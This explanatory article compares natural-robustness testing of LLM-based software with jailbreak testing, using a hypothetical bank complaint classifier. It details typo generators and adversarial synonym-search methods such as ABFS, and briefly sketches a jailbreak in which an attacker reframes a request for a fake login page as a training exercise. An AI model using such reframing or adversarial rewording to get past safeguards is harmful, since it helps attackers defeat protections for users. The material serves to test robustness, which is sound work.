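# Testing software built on language models against ordinary input variation, and how this differs from jailbreak testing

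## Two kinds of test for software built on a language model

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. Many applications are now built around an LLM. The rest of the application may be small, with code that joins a fixed instruction to the user's text, sends the combined text to the model and acts on the answer. *Assessing the Robustness of LLM-based NLP Software via Automated Testing* (Xiao, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "LLM-based NLP software" (NLP is natural language processing) for applications whose core component is a language model, whether they call the model directly or place it inside a longer pipeline. The term covers both ChatGPT and a program that reads financial news and marks each item as good or bad for the market.

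Older software tends to fail visibly, as when a web form rejects a malformed date. A language model accepts any text and nearly always returns something, so a misspelt word can cause the software to mishandle a request without any error message. In natural-robustness testing, testers look for such failures by changing inputs in ways an ordinary user might and checking whether the software still does its job. Jailbreak testing is concerned with deliberate misuse, in which someone tries to make the model give harmful help that its developer trained it to refuse. An input meant to do this is called a jailbreak.

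Researchers use the word "robustness" for both kinds of test. Kumar and Mishra's survey *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025) names the lack of standard definitions as one obstacle to comparing studies. Its own working definition covers typos, paraphrases, shifts in the data and deliberate manipulation, although its list of dimensions separates attacks from noisy input.

### A bank that sorts complaints

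Suppose, for example, that a bank receives customer messages through a web form, and a language model sorts each one as fraud, card payments, transfers, fees, account access or other. The bank uses a fixed instruction to list these categories and tell the model to reply with one of them and nothing else. Each category has its own team, and the fraud team answers within an hour, while the card payments team answers within three days.

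One customer writes, "Someone used my card in a shop I have never visited. Please block it today." The correct category is fraud. If the model labels it "card payments", the thief has three days to use the card.

*ABFS* (Xiao, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) writes the software's input as I = [P; x], which joins the fixed instruction P to the user's text x. The correct answer is y. A tester turns I into a changed input I′ for which y is still correct, gives I′ to the model, and checks whether the output still matches y. The more often it matches, the more robust the software is to that kind of change. The usual summary over a set of messages is the accuracy drop, which is accuracy on the originals minus accuracy on the changed versions. For example, a service that sorts 92 of 100 messages correctly, but only 85 of their misspelt versions, has a drop of seven percentage points. This idea of robustness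 comes from a general definition by the engineering body IEEE, which calls a component robust if it performs its specified functions under specified conditions for a specified period.

A changed answer is an error only if y is still correct. The opening example of *ABFS* replaces "boosting" with "dampening" in a sentence about investors' optimism. The model's answer changes from positive to negative, and the paper records this as an error. But news that dampens optimism is arguably bad news, in which case the model's new answer is correct.

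Which part of I the tester changes also matters. Xiao and colleagues treat the instruction P and the user text x as a whole and allow word changes in either. For the bank, this mixes two situations. A customer can misspell x but never changes P, so a change to P represents a different event, such as a developer later rewording the instruction.

Some testers leave out y and compare the new output with the old one. Ackerman, Rabinovich and colleagues (2024), in *A Novel Metric for Measuring the Robustness of Large Language Models*, define robustness as the relative insensitivity of a model's answers to changes that preserve meaning, and they point out that a model can be robust in this sense and still perform poorly. In one of their examples, Llama 2, an older open model from Meta, wrongly answered yes when asked whether the derivative of a continuous function is always continuous, but correctly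 answered no when the same question was in capitals. This change counts as instability under their definition, even though it made the answer match y.

Comparing outputs is practical because nobody needs to supply the correct answers. *LLMORPH* (2026) presents a tool of this type. The tester provides unlabelled text and chooses among 36 metamorphic relations, which are rules about how outputs should relate when the input changes in a known way. The drawback is that a bank service passes even if it sends the stolen-card message to the wrong team every time, however the customer spells it.

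### One message, three tests

The simplest test adds typing errors at random. A program produces versions of the message such as "Someone used my crad in a shop I have never visted", and the tester counts how often the software no longer classifies it as fraud. The errors can be more or less realistic. *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?* (2026) models them on real typing mistakes, such as hitting a neighbouring key, swapping two letters and omitting the space between two words. It also replaces letters at random, as a control that isn't modelled on human error.

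Current models lose accuracy under this treatment. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in its standard mode averaged 90.8% on general benchmarks with clean text and lost 9.3 points under keyboard noise. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) is a closer match to the bank. It tested 41 models on sorting users' requests by what the user wanted. Among the 28 stronger models, typing everything in lower case did no measurable harm, while typos did the most harm, though the amount varied widely between models. The model with the best score on clean text lost nearly nine times as much accuracy to typos as a later model of the same size from the same family.

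A second tester deliberately searches for a wording that changes the category. A program swaps words in the message for near-synonyms and, after each swap, checks the model's confidence that the category is fraud. It builds on the swaps that lower this confidence, and stops when the category changes or it reaches its query limit. It might end with "Somebody used my card in a store I have never visited", now filed under card payments. This result, like the bank, is invented, but Xiao and colleagues report a real one from 2024, in which changing "want" to "hope" and "debates" to "discussions" switched ChatGPT's label for a financial text from negative, with 91% confidence, to positive, with 96%.

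In the jailbreak test, the user is an attacker who, instead of submitting a complaint, asks for a working imitation of the bank's login page so that he can collect other people's passwords. When the model refuses the direct request, he presents it as a training exercise for the bank's own fraud staff and, if that fails, as something else. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues, 2025) defines jailbreaking as crafting prompts that get past a model's safeguards and lead to unsafe output. Even if the model produces such output, the attacker sees it only if the surrounding software passes it on. A sorter that keeps only a category name would discard the rest.

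| | Random typos | Search for word changes | Jailbreak attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined writer | A customer in a hurry | A customer who happens on an unlucky wording | Someone who wants harmful help and will keep trying |
| What must stay the same | The meaning of the message, and so its correct category | The meaning and the correct category, with a limit on how many words may change | The harmful aim of the request, and the model's refusal |
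| How inputs are picked | By chance, from a stated set of slips | By using the model's answers to look for a version that fails | By an attacker, or a tester in that role, who may rewrite everything |
| What counts as failure | The category is wrong | The search finds a version with the wrong category | The model gives the harmful help |

### Who wrote the text, and how the tester found it

The supposed author of the text and the tester's method of choosing it both change from left to right across the table, so the columns don't form a single scale from harmless to hostile.

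A text alone may not reveal where it came from or what its writer wanted. A misspelling such as "crad" can be a slip or an attempt to get a word past a filter, and Kumar and Mishra note that researchers have used typographical errors as a means of attack. The distinction between mistakes and attacks still matters for deciding who has to prepare for what. The EU's AI Act also makes this distinction. The duties that *Towards Assuring EU AI Act Compliance and Adversarial Robustness of LLMs* (2024) extracts from the Act include resilience to "errors, faults or inconsistencies" under Article 15(4) and, separately, measures against adversarial attacks under Article 15(5).

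Random sampling and search can give very different results for the same model. Suppose the stolen-card message has 1,000 admissible rewordings with the same meaning, and ten of them make the model answer "card payments". A tester who draws one at random has a 1% chance of seeing a failure, and one who draws twenty independently has about an 18% chance of seeing at least one. A tester using a perfect search always finds one of the ten and records the message as a failure. Random sampling estimates how often the service goes wrong, provided that customers' wordings resemble the draws, while the search establishes that a failing version exists.

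The theoretical literature makes a similar distinction. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) defines adversarial robustness as one minus the largest risk over all admissible attacks, and defines a separate quantity for how little the model's outputs shift under small changes to the input. *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models* (Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues, 2026) treats the change to an input as a random variable. Its experiments draw 200 changes for each example, including keyboard typos, altered formatting and invisible characters, all of which leave the prompt equivalent to the original for a human reader.

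Sampling can also find changes that improve the answer, as it did with the calculus question in capitals. Ackerman and colleagues observe that improvement is not typical of adversarial tests but happens easily under ordinary variation. This is because a search that stops at the first wrong answer has no way to record a change that helped.

Much published work falls between the typo test and the jailbreak test. *ABFS*, for example, has "natural robustness testing" in its full title, and the texts it produces are meant to look like ordinary writing. On average, its successful cases change about 1% of the words. But the method finds these cases through a search guided by the model's confidence, and the paper calls them natural adversarial test cases and recommends them as a guide to weaknesses that attackers might exploit. The inputs are therefore meant to resemble an ordinary writer's but are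 selected as an adversary would select them.

When Llama-2-13b classified film reviews, Xiao and colleagues found a misleading version for 98.064% of inputs. StressTest, an older method that uses preset rules and random noise, found one for 13.273%. The two methods also make different kinds of change, so the gap is not due to searching alone. The higher figure means that almost every review has a similar wording that the model misclassifies. It does not mean that the model gets 98% of slightly reworded reviews wrong, and a bank that read it that way would scrap a service that might be adequate.

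Conversely, a tester can imitate a malicious user without searching for new attacks. For example, the tester may run a fixed set of known jailbreak prompts without adapting any of them to the model's replies.

In both of their papers, Xiao and colleagues confusingly call the model under test "the threat model". In security work, a threat model is the set of assumptions about an attacker's goals, access, knowledge and number of attempts. A natural-robustness test with random typos has no attacker, so it has no threat model in this sense.

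### The sameness that a jailbreak breaks

One could argue, with some reason, that a jailbreak test is only another robustness test. If the model refuses a plain request for a fake login page, it should also refuse the same request when it is disguised, just as the software should still label the stolen-card message as fraud when the customer misspells it. In both cases the tester expects some aspect of the output to stay the same, and the software fails if it changes. One could keep the definition and replace y with the refusal.

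Jailbreak testing permits a wider range of changes to the input than testing against ordinary variation does. In the typo test and the word-change search, I′ has to stay close to I and preserve everything the customer meant. Peláez-González and colleagues point out that users can enter any string into their part of a chat model's input, restricted only by the model's vocabulary. An attacker can therefore change the language, add three pages of fiction or begin with an innocent question, as long as he keeps his aim of getting an answer that helps him do harm. MLCommons (2026), a consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, describes even single-turn jailbreaks, which use one message with no follow-up, as carefully crafted prompts that try to bypass safeguards, and its description does not include closeness to an original text.

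The two kinds of test also have different standards of failure. The bank's software fails if it chooses the wrong category from the bank's list. In jailbreak testing, harmful help comes in degrees. A model may refuse politely and then supply half the instructions, so somebody has to decide whether that counts as a failure.

### How one product separates them

IBM sells tools for monitoring AI systems, and its *Metrics computation with the Python SDK* lists "Natural Robustness" and "Adversarial robustness" as separate metrics. To measure natural robustness, according to IBM's *Natural Robustness metric* (2025), the software takes a sample of records, five unless the user asks for more, and alters each by changing punctuation or letter case, adding typos and paraphrasing. It then compares each response with the response to the unaltered record. The metric doesn't check whether responses are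 correct, so a bank service that consistently gave the same wrong answer would score well.

The published formula divides the number of changes that caused a different response by the total number of changes, so a model whose answer changed every time would score 1.0. But according to the same page, a score near 1.0 is a sign of robustness, and according to the list of metrics, higher means more stable. Presumably the intended score is one minus the printed fraction, but anyone who relies on it should check.

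IBM's *Adversarial robustness evaluation metric* (2025) describes the other metric, which tests the model with jailbreaks and with prompt injections, texts meant to override the application's instruction. A detector searches each response for phrases from a fixed list of refusals, and a response without an explicit refusal counts against the application. IBM acknowledges that the phrase list can underrate an application that deflects a harmful request in other ways, and calls the score a lower bound. IBM's separate *Jailbreak Metric* covers only jailbreak risk and uses a model called Granite Guardian instead of a phrase list.

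The bank's sorter is an example, and IBM lists text classification among the tasks for this metric. The sorter might reply "other" to the request for a fake login page. That is the right category and doesn't help anyone steal a password, but the detector would mark it as a weakness because it contains no phrase of refusal.

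## Choosing which input changes to test

A bank's customers vary their messages in more ways than IBM's natural-robustness metric covers. The variations depend partly on the channel, since dictated messages and scanned letters contain different kinds of errors. The table shows twelve kinds of change to the stolen-card message, mostly to its first sentence.

| Kind of change | The message afterwards | How it arises |
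|---|---|---|
| Neighbouring-key typo | Someone used my csrd in a shop I have never visited. | A finger lands one key away |
| Swapped letters | Someoen used my card in a shop I have never visited. | Two hands type out of step |
| Split or merged words | Some one used mycard in a shop I have never visited. | A stray or missed press of the space bar |
| Lost punctuation and capitals | someone used my card in a shop i have never visited please block it today | Hurried typing on a phone |
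| Spacing and padding | """Someone used my card in a shop I have never visited.""" | Pasting from a spreadsheet or another form |
| Speech fillers | Um, someone, like, used my card in a shop I have, you know, never visited. | Dictation |
| Synonyms | Someone used my card in a store I have never visited. | A different vocabulary |
| Changed syntax | In a shop I have never visited, someone used my card. | A different habit of building sentences |
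| Free paraphrase | There's a purchase on my card that I didn't make, from a shop I've never set foot in. | Another customer with the same problem |
| Added personal context | I've banked with you for twenty years and I'm very upset. Someone used my card in a shop I have never visited. | A customer who wants the bank to understand |
| Dialect or non-native phrasing | Someone used my card in a shop I ain't never visited. Or: Someone has used my card in shop where I never was. | The English the customer speaks |
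| Scanning errors | Sorneone used my card in a sh0p I have never visited. | Software that turns a picture of a letter into text |

Autocorrection on phones can turn a typo into a real but wrong word, so that the customer complains about "a ship I have never visited". This kind of error is easy to overlook, and a spelling checker would miss it because every word is spelt correctly.

Two kinds of change applied at the same rate can differ in severity. A language model receives text as tokens, which are common words or fragments of words, and a misspelling can break one familiar token into several rare ones. *When Is Noise Response Universal?* (2026) tests scanning errors, keyboard typos, swapped letters and dropped words. It found that character edits disturbed the sequence of tokens six to seven times as much as word edits at the same rate, for the three language-model tokenisers it compared.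 *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* likewise found that keyboard noise fragmented English text two to three times as much as filler words did. If a tester applies every change at 10% and ranks the results, the ranking will therefore partly reflect how much each change disturbs the tokens. It makes more sense to set each rate by how often that kind of change happens.

### What the operator can settle in advance

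Besides the instruction and the user's text, some applications send the model worked examples (sample inputs with their correct answers) and retrieved documents (passages the software looks up and adds, such as a list of fees). The user's text can contain typos, fillers, dialect and personal context. The instruction and the worked examples can vary in layout, wording and order. Retrieved documents and customers' attachments can contain scanning errors.

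The bank writes its own instruction, so it can remove that source of variation. The instruction lists six categories, which can be arranged in 720 orders. The developer can try several orders before launch and settle on one. An average over all 720 would not measure the service the bank runs, which uses only that order. The same applies to any worked examples. Testing the instruction helps the bank choose a good version, and the bank needs to repeat the test only when someone edits the instruction or replaces the model.

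The bank can't choose how customers write, though it can put a hint beside the web form or run a spelling corrector before the model sees the message. If there is a corrector, the test should include it, because customers depend on the whole software and not on the model alone. The bank has control over only some retrieved documents, since it can tidy its own help pages but not a letter that a customer photographed.

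Researchers who want to measure how well a system tolerates noisy user input therefore leave the instruction unchanged. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) puts typos only in the questions and passages, so that the task specification stays the same.

### Logs and surveys

Past messages are the best guide to how customers write. A tester can draw a random sample of them, mark every departure from standard written English, and note the channel, the number of words affected and which kinds of departure occur together. The sample needn't be huge, since 300 messages have about a 95% chance of including at least one instance of a fault that occurs in one message in a hundred. Logs may miss customers who struggle to write and telephone instead, and a new service has no logs.

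A survey can help testers choose input changes that are likely to occur in practice. *NLPerturbator* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2024) used one to study requests for computer code. The code models it tested have long been superseded, but its method of choosing changes is still worth copying. Two researchers separately listed changes drawn from 43 papers on the robustness of language models and from their own experience, then merged the lists into 25 categories. The team showed practitioners an example of each category and asked whether it was natural and might occur when someone asks a model for code. They received 57 replies and counted only the 52 from people who had used a model this way.

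"Yes" was the most common answer for 18 of the 25 categories. Support for these ranged from 96.2% for replacing a word with a synonym to 50% for repeating a short word and for swapping two neighbouring words. The 18 also include extra and missing spaces, missing letters, dropped prepositions, keyboard typos, stray capitals, changes between active and passive voice, and turning a command into a question. The seven rejected categories include adding a web address, replacing a character at random, and three ways of scrambling the letters of a word. More than 70% of respondents said no to the random replacement and the three scrambles, although earlier robustness studies had used all four.

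The survey also asked whether several kinds of change could occur in one request. Forty-five of the 52 thought so, and between them they named 80 combinations. Chen and colleagues kept the three that came up more than five times, which pair a keyboard typo with an extra space, a repeated letter or a missing letter. A test that applies only one change at a time would miss such messages. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), whose inputs are short user requests much like the bank's, tests typos, swapped words, lower case without punctuation, and missing accents one by one, and then all together in a mixed profile.

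This method has two limits. First, respondents said what could happen, which is weaker evidence than a count of what does, and they were mostly developers and researchers. A bank would do better to ask the staff who read complaints. Second, a program can imitate a realistic kind of change badly, so someone has to read a sample of its output. Synonym replacement ranked first in the survey, but when Chen and colleagues automated their categories, two of the researchers judged only 21.3% of the program's synonym replacements natural in one set of coding problems and 41.2% in the other. In one case the program changed a request about "odd digits" to "queer digits". Chen and colleagues corrected the bad cases by hand before they tested any model.

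### Ready-made generators and the perturber catalogue

Once the tester has a list of kinds, a program can produce the altered messages. A good typo generator has to imitate many details of how people type. The one by Zhao and colleagues uses the keyboard layout of the language in question. It picks words with probability proportional to the square root of their length, so "visited" is nearly twice as likely to receive a typo as "my", and it favours the middle and end of a word. It then replaces a letter with one next to it on the keyboard, inserts a letter, deletes one, or swaps two that are typed with different hands. After each typo, it halves that word's chance of receiving another. It leaves numbers unchanged, whether they are written in digits or words. Zhao and colleagues concede that this makes the typos slightly less realistic, but changing £50 to £40 would change the facts of the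 complaint.

English-speaking judges found an average of 10 out of 15 sentences natural when a program added typos based on the keyboard layout, against 4.79 out of 15 when a program made the same four kinds of edit without regard to the keyboard. Models also performed better on the keyboard-aware typos, possibly because their training text contains many real typos. A crude typo generator may therefore make a service look more fragile than it is.

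For a wider range of changes, Tran (2026), in *perturber*, presents a tool from IBM Research with 68 changes in 11 families. One family returns the text unchanged, as a reference. The others cover:

- word-level noise, including typos, missing apostrophes and synonyms
- characters, including letter case, accents and look-alike letters
- layout, such as hard line breaks and tabs
- equivalent conventions for dates, abbreviations and quotation marks
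- padding before and after the text
- an added opening, such as an emotional plea
- paraphrases
- reordered or negated framings of the task
- the structure of a JSON Schema, a machine-readable description of the form an answer must take
- hidden instructions

Each call to the tool makes exactly one change, and a tester combines changes by feeding the output of one call into the next. The order matters because capitalising each word of "hello world" and then deleting the space gives "HelloWorld", while the reverse order gives "Helloworld". For changes made by rule, the tester supplies a seed, a number that fixes the program's random choices so that the same seed always gives the same text. Tran wants this strictness because researchers keep rewriting the same changes for themselves, so results for "typos" in two studies may describe different edits. The tool doesn't run or score the model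 under test. It can reproduce ten changes from Brittlebench, a separate robustness benchmark, so that testers can compare results.

Tran marks a change as in scope if it preserves meaning and a real user could produce it. Eight changes fall outside, including those that hide instructions in invisible characters. The criteria are still broad enough to include a control character that makes many programs display the text backwards, which few people complaining about a stolen card will ever type. The bank therefore still has to choose which changes from the catalogue to test.

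The distinction between rules and models matters most for typos, which the catalogue offers in both forms. "realistic_typos" applies rules for keyboard slips, common misspellings, doubled letters, missed spaces and sound-based errors, while "typo_paraphrase" uses a language model to rewrite the text with the kind of typos people make. Tran warns that the two may affect a model differently. With rule-made typos, the tester knows exactly what changed and can repeat it. A model rewriting the message may also alter its wording, and then the tester can't tell whether a wrong category came from the spelling or the new words. The rules can also produce typos that people are unlikely to make, such as "hWahc is a chemical change?", which Tran presents as a plausible accident.

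### How many errors real people leave

In *Observations on Typing from 136 Million Keystrokes* (2018), Dhakal, Feit and colleagues had about 169,000 volunteers copy 15 English sentences on physical keyboards. After corrections, the volunteers left 1.17% of characters wrong on average, and nine in ten left less than 2.66% wrong. In *How do People Type on Mobile Devices?* (2019), Palin, Feit and colleagues gave the same task to 37,370 people on phones and other mobile devices, who left 2.34% wrong. Over half of those errors were wrong letters, a third were missing letters, and the rest were extra letters.

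Experimenters usually count altered words, so these per-character error rates need converting. If errors fell independently on each character, a rate of 1.17% would spoil about 6% of five-letter words, and 2.34% would spoil about 11%. Real errors cluster, so the true shares are somewhat lower. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* alters 5, 10 or 20% of words, which spans ordinary to poor typists. Zhao and colleagues alter 10, 40 or 70%, and the upper two rates are stress tests that reveal little about how the bank's software would perform on a normal day.

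The number of errors in each word matters too. *PARSE* (Lacalamita, 2026), a framework for testing how a prompt's language affects a model's output, alters 15% of words by default and changes about 60% of the characters in each. This alters roughly 9% of all characters, nearly eight times the average that Dhakal and colleagues found and nearly four times the figure for phones. *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?* shows why concentrating errors in fewer words distorts a test. Three edits in each of 20% of the words did about twice as much damage as one edit in each of 50%, since a reader can usually work out a word with a single error from its context. With only one error per affected word, accuracy stayed flat until about 12% of words contained an error.

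In short messages, the actual typo rate can differ from the rate testers set. The full stolen-card message has 15 words, so a 10% rate means one or two typos. At 5%, a five-word message gets no typos if the program rounds to the nearest whole number, as Zhao and colleagues' does, and one if the program always adds at least one, as Chen and colleagues' does. Testers should therefore report both rates.

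The typing studies probably understate the error rate in complaints. Their volunteers came from a typing-test website, many were young, and they were copying correctly spelled text from the screen. A customer who has just lost money has no text to copy and may not know how to spell "unauthorised". Palin and colleagues also mention a field study in which 12 people typed about 34 keystrokes per session and left about two words uncorrected. That would be more than a quarter of the words, a far higher rate than in the copying tests. Twelve people is a small sample, but the gap is a good reason to count errors in the bank's own logs and to test a second, higher rate in the meantime.

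### When a model writes the variation

Rules can't produce a good free paraphrase, so testers usually ask a language model for one. But the model may make the message clearer than the original. Asked to reword the stolen-card complaint, it might write, "I would like to report an unauthorised transaction on my card and request an immediate block." This is tidier than what most customers write, and "unauthorised transaction" points more plainly to the fraud team than "someone used my card" does. A pass would then show only that the software handles clear wording, although the test was meant to check varied wording.

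Tran's catalogue calls free paraphrase "confounded" because a paraphrase can raise accuracy as well as lower it. This is a caution rather than a measured result, but it is easy to act on. The catalogue also offers separate vocabulary and syntax changes, which limit what the rewriting model may do. An even better option is to have several people reword the same complaint without seeing one another's versions.

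Model-written text can also change the meaning of the original. Tran had a second model judge whether each change kept the meaning, but the check used only six source texts. In one example, the judge accepted a change from "What is the capital of France" to a question beginning "Why did the capital of France".

Dialect raises the same choice between rules and models. For grammar, PARSE uses 189 rules drawn from an atlas of the world's varieties of English. One rule removes linking verbs, turning "She is happy" into "She happy", after the program checks that the sentence contains one. For whole dialects, such as Indian English or African American Vernacular English, PARSE asks GPT-4o-mini to rewrite the prompt. Lacalamita warns that a model trained on few or stereotyped examples of a dialect may write a caricature. The rules avoid that fault, but no one speaks in otherwise standard sentences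 with a single altered verb. Neither method can replace speakers of the dialect when the bank wants to know whether it serves them equally well.

### A test plan for the bank

In this hypothetical plan, the bank's staff have read 300 past messages and found that most came from phones. The most common departures from standard writing were lower case and missing punctuation, and a few customers dictated their messages or sent photographed letters. The tester then draws 300 other messages, 50 from each category, because a simple random sample might contain very few about fraud. Two complaint handlers agree on the correct category for each message before testing begins.

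| Change | How the tester makes it | Rate or extent | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference) | Send each original twice | – | 300 |
| Typing errors, ordinary | Keyboard-aware rules, one slip per word | 10% of words | 300 |
| Typing errors, heavy | The same rules | 20% of words | 300 |
| Lost capitals and punctuation | Rule | Whole message | 300 |
| Split or merged words | Rule | One per message | 300 |
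| Padding | Rule that adds blank lines and quotation marks | Both ends of the message | 300 |
| Dictation | Rules that add fillers and swap words that sound alike | One filler per ten words, one swap per message | 300 |
| Mixed | Lower case, no punctuation, a merged word and typos | Typos in 10% of words | 300 |
| Personal context | Opening sentences from other logged messages | One or two sentences | 300 |
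| Synonyms, syntax and paraphrase | Three members of staff reword each message separately | One version from each person | 100 |
| Dialect and non-native phrasing | Speakers from the bank's main customer groups rewrite messages as they would send them | Whole message | 60 |
| Scanning errors | Print the messages, photograph them and run the bank's own text-recognition software | Whatever errors result | 100 |

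The reference row is needed because a model can give different answers to identical text, even at the setting meant to make it most consistent, as Lacalamita points out. Without that row, the tester would attribute some of this variation to the typos. The scanning row uses real photographs because the bank already owns the equipment, and no table of confusable letters will match that equipment's particular faults.

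None of the rules change amounts, dates, account numbers, names or negations. Removing "never" from "a shop I have never visited", for example, would change the complaint. Before the run, the tester reads 30 outputs from each rule and repairs any rule that produces text no customer would send. The borrowed opening sentences need closer checking, because one that mentions a late fee or a forgotten password would give the message a second subject.

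The tester keeps the instruction, the order of the categories, the model version and its settings fixed throughout the run, and records them with the seeds. Several wordings of the instruction were compared separately before launch. The plan excludes hidden instructions and requests for harmful help, which the bank tests separately.

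## Producing the changed inputs by random sampling or by search

The bank's plan sets the kinds of change and their rates, but a program still has to pick the specific texts. The stolen-card message alone has several hundred possible single typos and more than a hundred thousand pairs of typos. Under the plan, the program picks among them at random. A program can also search, using the model's answers to decide which text to try next.

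### What a random sample estimates

Random sampling estimates how often customers would meet a failure. The tester draws a message, draws a changed version of it, sends that version to the software and records whether the category is wrong. Over many draws, the share of wrong categories approaches

failure rate = Σ p(x) · q(x′ | x) · fail(x′)

where the sum runs over every message x and every version x′ of it. Here p(x) is the chance of drawing the message x, q(x′ | x) is the chance of then drawing the version x′, and fail(x′) is 1 if the software gets x′ wrong and 0 if it doesn't.

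The result describes real customers only if p and q match what those customers write. Suppose again that a message has 1,000 rewordings and that ten of them fail. A tester who gives each rewording an equal chance of being sampled will estimate a failure rate of 1%. But the true rate is at least 5% if one of those ten is a phrase that 5% of customers would use, and close to zero if all ten contain words that hardly anyone writes.

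The bank's plan gives most kinds of change the same 300 messages, however common each kind is, so the tester has to weight the results afterwards. Suppose 60% of real messages are clean and the software misfiles 1% of them, 30% are in lower case and it misfiles 2%, and 10% contain typos and it misfiles 8%. The overall failure rate is then 0.6 + 0.6 + 0.8 = 2.0%, whereas a plain average of the three rates would give 3.7%. The tester also has to weight the categories, because the plan draws 50 messages from each even though fraud may be rare.

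Random sampling is a slow way to find rare failures. If one message in 10,000 triggers a particular failure, a tester needs about 30,000 random messages for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A bank that receives a million messages a year would see the same failure about 100 times.

### The four parts of a search

Xiao and colleagues built AORTA, a testing framework that treats the search for a failure-causing text as an optimisation problem. It divides the problem into four parts, and a tester can replace any one of them without changing the others.

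The goal is a number that the program tries to lower. In classification, this is the model's confidence in the correct category, and the search succeeds when the model becomes more confident in another category. The permitted changes determine which texts the program can build. AORTA's options include synonyms, edits to characters and words, and back-translation, which translates a text into another language and back. Constraints then rule out some of these texts, for example by limiting the share of changed words or by protecting stop words, very common words such as "of" and "is". The search method determines which of the remaining texts the program tries, and in what order.

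Let C(I) be the set of texts that the permitted changes can produce from the original input I within the constraints, and let L(I′, y) be the model's confidence in the correct answer y when it is given the text I′. The program searches C(I) for a text I′ that minimizes L(I′, y). The papers on these methods define the ideal test case as the misleading text closest to the original, but their programs stop at the first misleading text they find, which may not be the closest.

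A message with 20 replaceable words and 25 synonyms for each has 26²⁰ versions, or about 2 × 10²⁸, which is too many to try. The shortcut that takes the least computation is greedy search, in which the program makes the most damaging change it can find, keeps it and looks for the next. PWWS (2019) and TextFooler (2020) both replace words greedily, and differ mainly in how they rank the words and check the replacements. Both were built for neural networks much smaller than today's language models.

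There are more thorough methods, but they are slower. LEAP, from the same research group as AORTA, uses particle swarm optimisation, which moves a population of candidate texts through the search space together. Xiao and colleagues left methods of this type out of their main comparison because each test case took more than 500 minutes to produce.

### ABFS, step by step

Xiao and colleagues published adaptive best-first search (ABFS) in March 2025 as a compromise between greedy search and swarm search.

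Before searching, the program prepares a list of replacements. It works out each word's part of speech and looks the word up in WordNet, a database in which linguists grouped English words by meaning. It keeps up to 25 synonyms per word, choosing those whose numerical representations are closest to the original word's. The search then runs as follows:

1. Put the original input in a queue, ordered by the model's confidence in the correct category, with the lowest confidence first.
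2. Take the first text out of the queue.
3. Delete each of its words in turn and have the model classify what is left. The more the deletion hurts, the more important the word.
4. Correct each word's importance by adding the average of the last five score changes on record for that word.
5. Going from the most important word to the least, try the synonyms. Add a new text to the queue only if the model's confidence is lower than for the best text so far.
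6. If a new text changes the category, return it and stop. Otherwise go back to step 2, unless the queue is empty or the program has used up its allowance of queries.

The importance score in step 3 is the fall in the model's confidence in the original category when a word is deleted. If the deletion changes the category, the score also includes the rise in confidence in the new category. Suppose deleting "never" cuts the model's confidence in fraud from 0.93 to 0.40 and raises its confidence in card payments from 0.04 to 0.55. The word then scores 0.53 + 0.51 = 1.04.

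Step 4 is the "adaptive" part. A single deletion can have an unusual effect, so ABFS adds the average change recorded for that word in texts it examined earlier. A word with a score of 0.10 and an average past change of 0.04 gets 0.14, which may move it ahead of other words in the ranking.

### Where greedy search gets stuck

To illustrate what the queue adds, suppose that only three words in the sentence "Someone used my card in a shop I have never visited" have an admissible synonym, and that each has one. There are then eight possible texts.

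| Replacements in the sentence | Confidence in "fraud" |
|---|---|
| None | 0.93 |
| "store" | 0.82 |
| "utilised" | 0.71 |
| "Somebody" | 0.90 |
| "store" and "utilised" | 0.84 |
| "utilised" and "Somebody" | 0.86 |
| "store" and "Somebody" | 0.46, against 0.49 for "card payments" |
| All three | 0.88 |

A greedy search compares the three single replacements and picks "utilised", which lowers the confidence to 0.71. Adding "store" or "Somebody" then raises the confidence, so the search gets stuck without finding a failure.

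Suppose ABFS ranks "shop" as the most important word, followed by "used" and "Someone". It tries "store" first and adds that text to the queue because its score, 0.82, is below the original 0.93. The text with "utilised" scores 0.71 and also joins the queue. The text with "Somebody" scores 0.90 and is not added. ABFS then expands the "utilised" text and, like the greedy search, fails to change the category. But the queue still holds the text with "store". When ABFS adds "Somebody" to it, the category changes to card payments.

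The outcome depends on the order of the words. If "used" had come first, the best confidence would already have been 0.71 when ABFS reached "store", and the rule in step 5 would have discarded that text. The queue would then have run empty without ABFS finding the failing text. So when ABFS finds no failing text, the tester can't conclude that every version of the message is safe.

The example takes about 40 calls to the model, most of them for deletions, although eight calls would have been enough to test every text. The method is only worth using when there are far too many possible texts to try them all.

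### How well ABFS did

Xiao and colleagues tested ABFS on three classification tasks: the sentiment of financial news, the topic of news articles, and the sentiment of film reviews. The five models, all open and from 2023 or early 2024, were Mistral-7B, Llama-2-13B, Llama-2-70B, InternLM2-20B and Yi-34B, where "B" stands for billions of parameters. They used 1,000 texts for each of the 15 combinations of task and model.

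The test success rate ranged from 43.4% to 99.0%, depending on the setting. On film reviews with Llama-2-13B, ABFS reached 98.1%, PWWS, which uses greedy search, reached 89.1%, and StressTest reached 13.3%. StressTest is a weak baseline because it doesn't use the model's confidence to choose its changes.

Xiao and colleagues also switched off parts of ABFS to measure what each contributes. On the same film reviews, best-first search without the correction for past results reached 97.0%. The queue added about eight percentage points to greedy search, and the correction added one more. PWWS, which has neither, was still far ahead of StressTest. But other methods that replace words with synonyms and track the model's confidence did less well, such as TextFooler, which reached only 62.9%.

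The choice of permitted changes mattered even more. When ABFS used the same search but inserted, deleted and replaced words at random instead of using synonyms from WordNet, its success rate on the film reviews fell to 1.5%. With synonyms from GloVe, an older set of word representations, it was 77.4%. A low success rate can therefore mean either that the model is robust or that the tester chose the wrong changes.

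Averaged over all 15 settings, ABFS reached about 74% and PWWS 68%. An older method beat ABFS in four of them:

| Task and model | ABFS | Best older method |
|---|---|---|
| Financial news, Llama-2-70B | 85.6% | TextFooler, 88.9% |
| News topics, Mistral-7B | 43.4% | PWWS, 44.2% |
| News topics, Llama-2-70B | 55.2% | PWWS, 56.5% |
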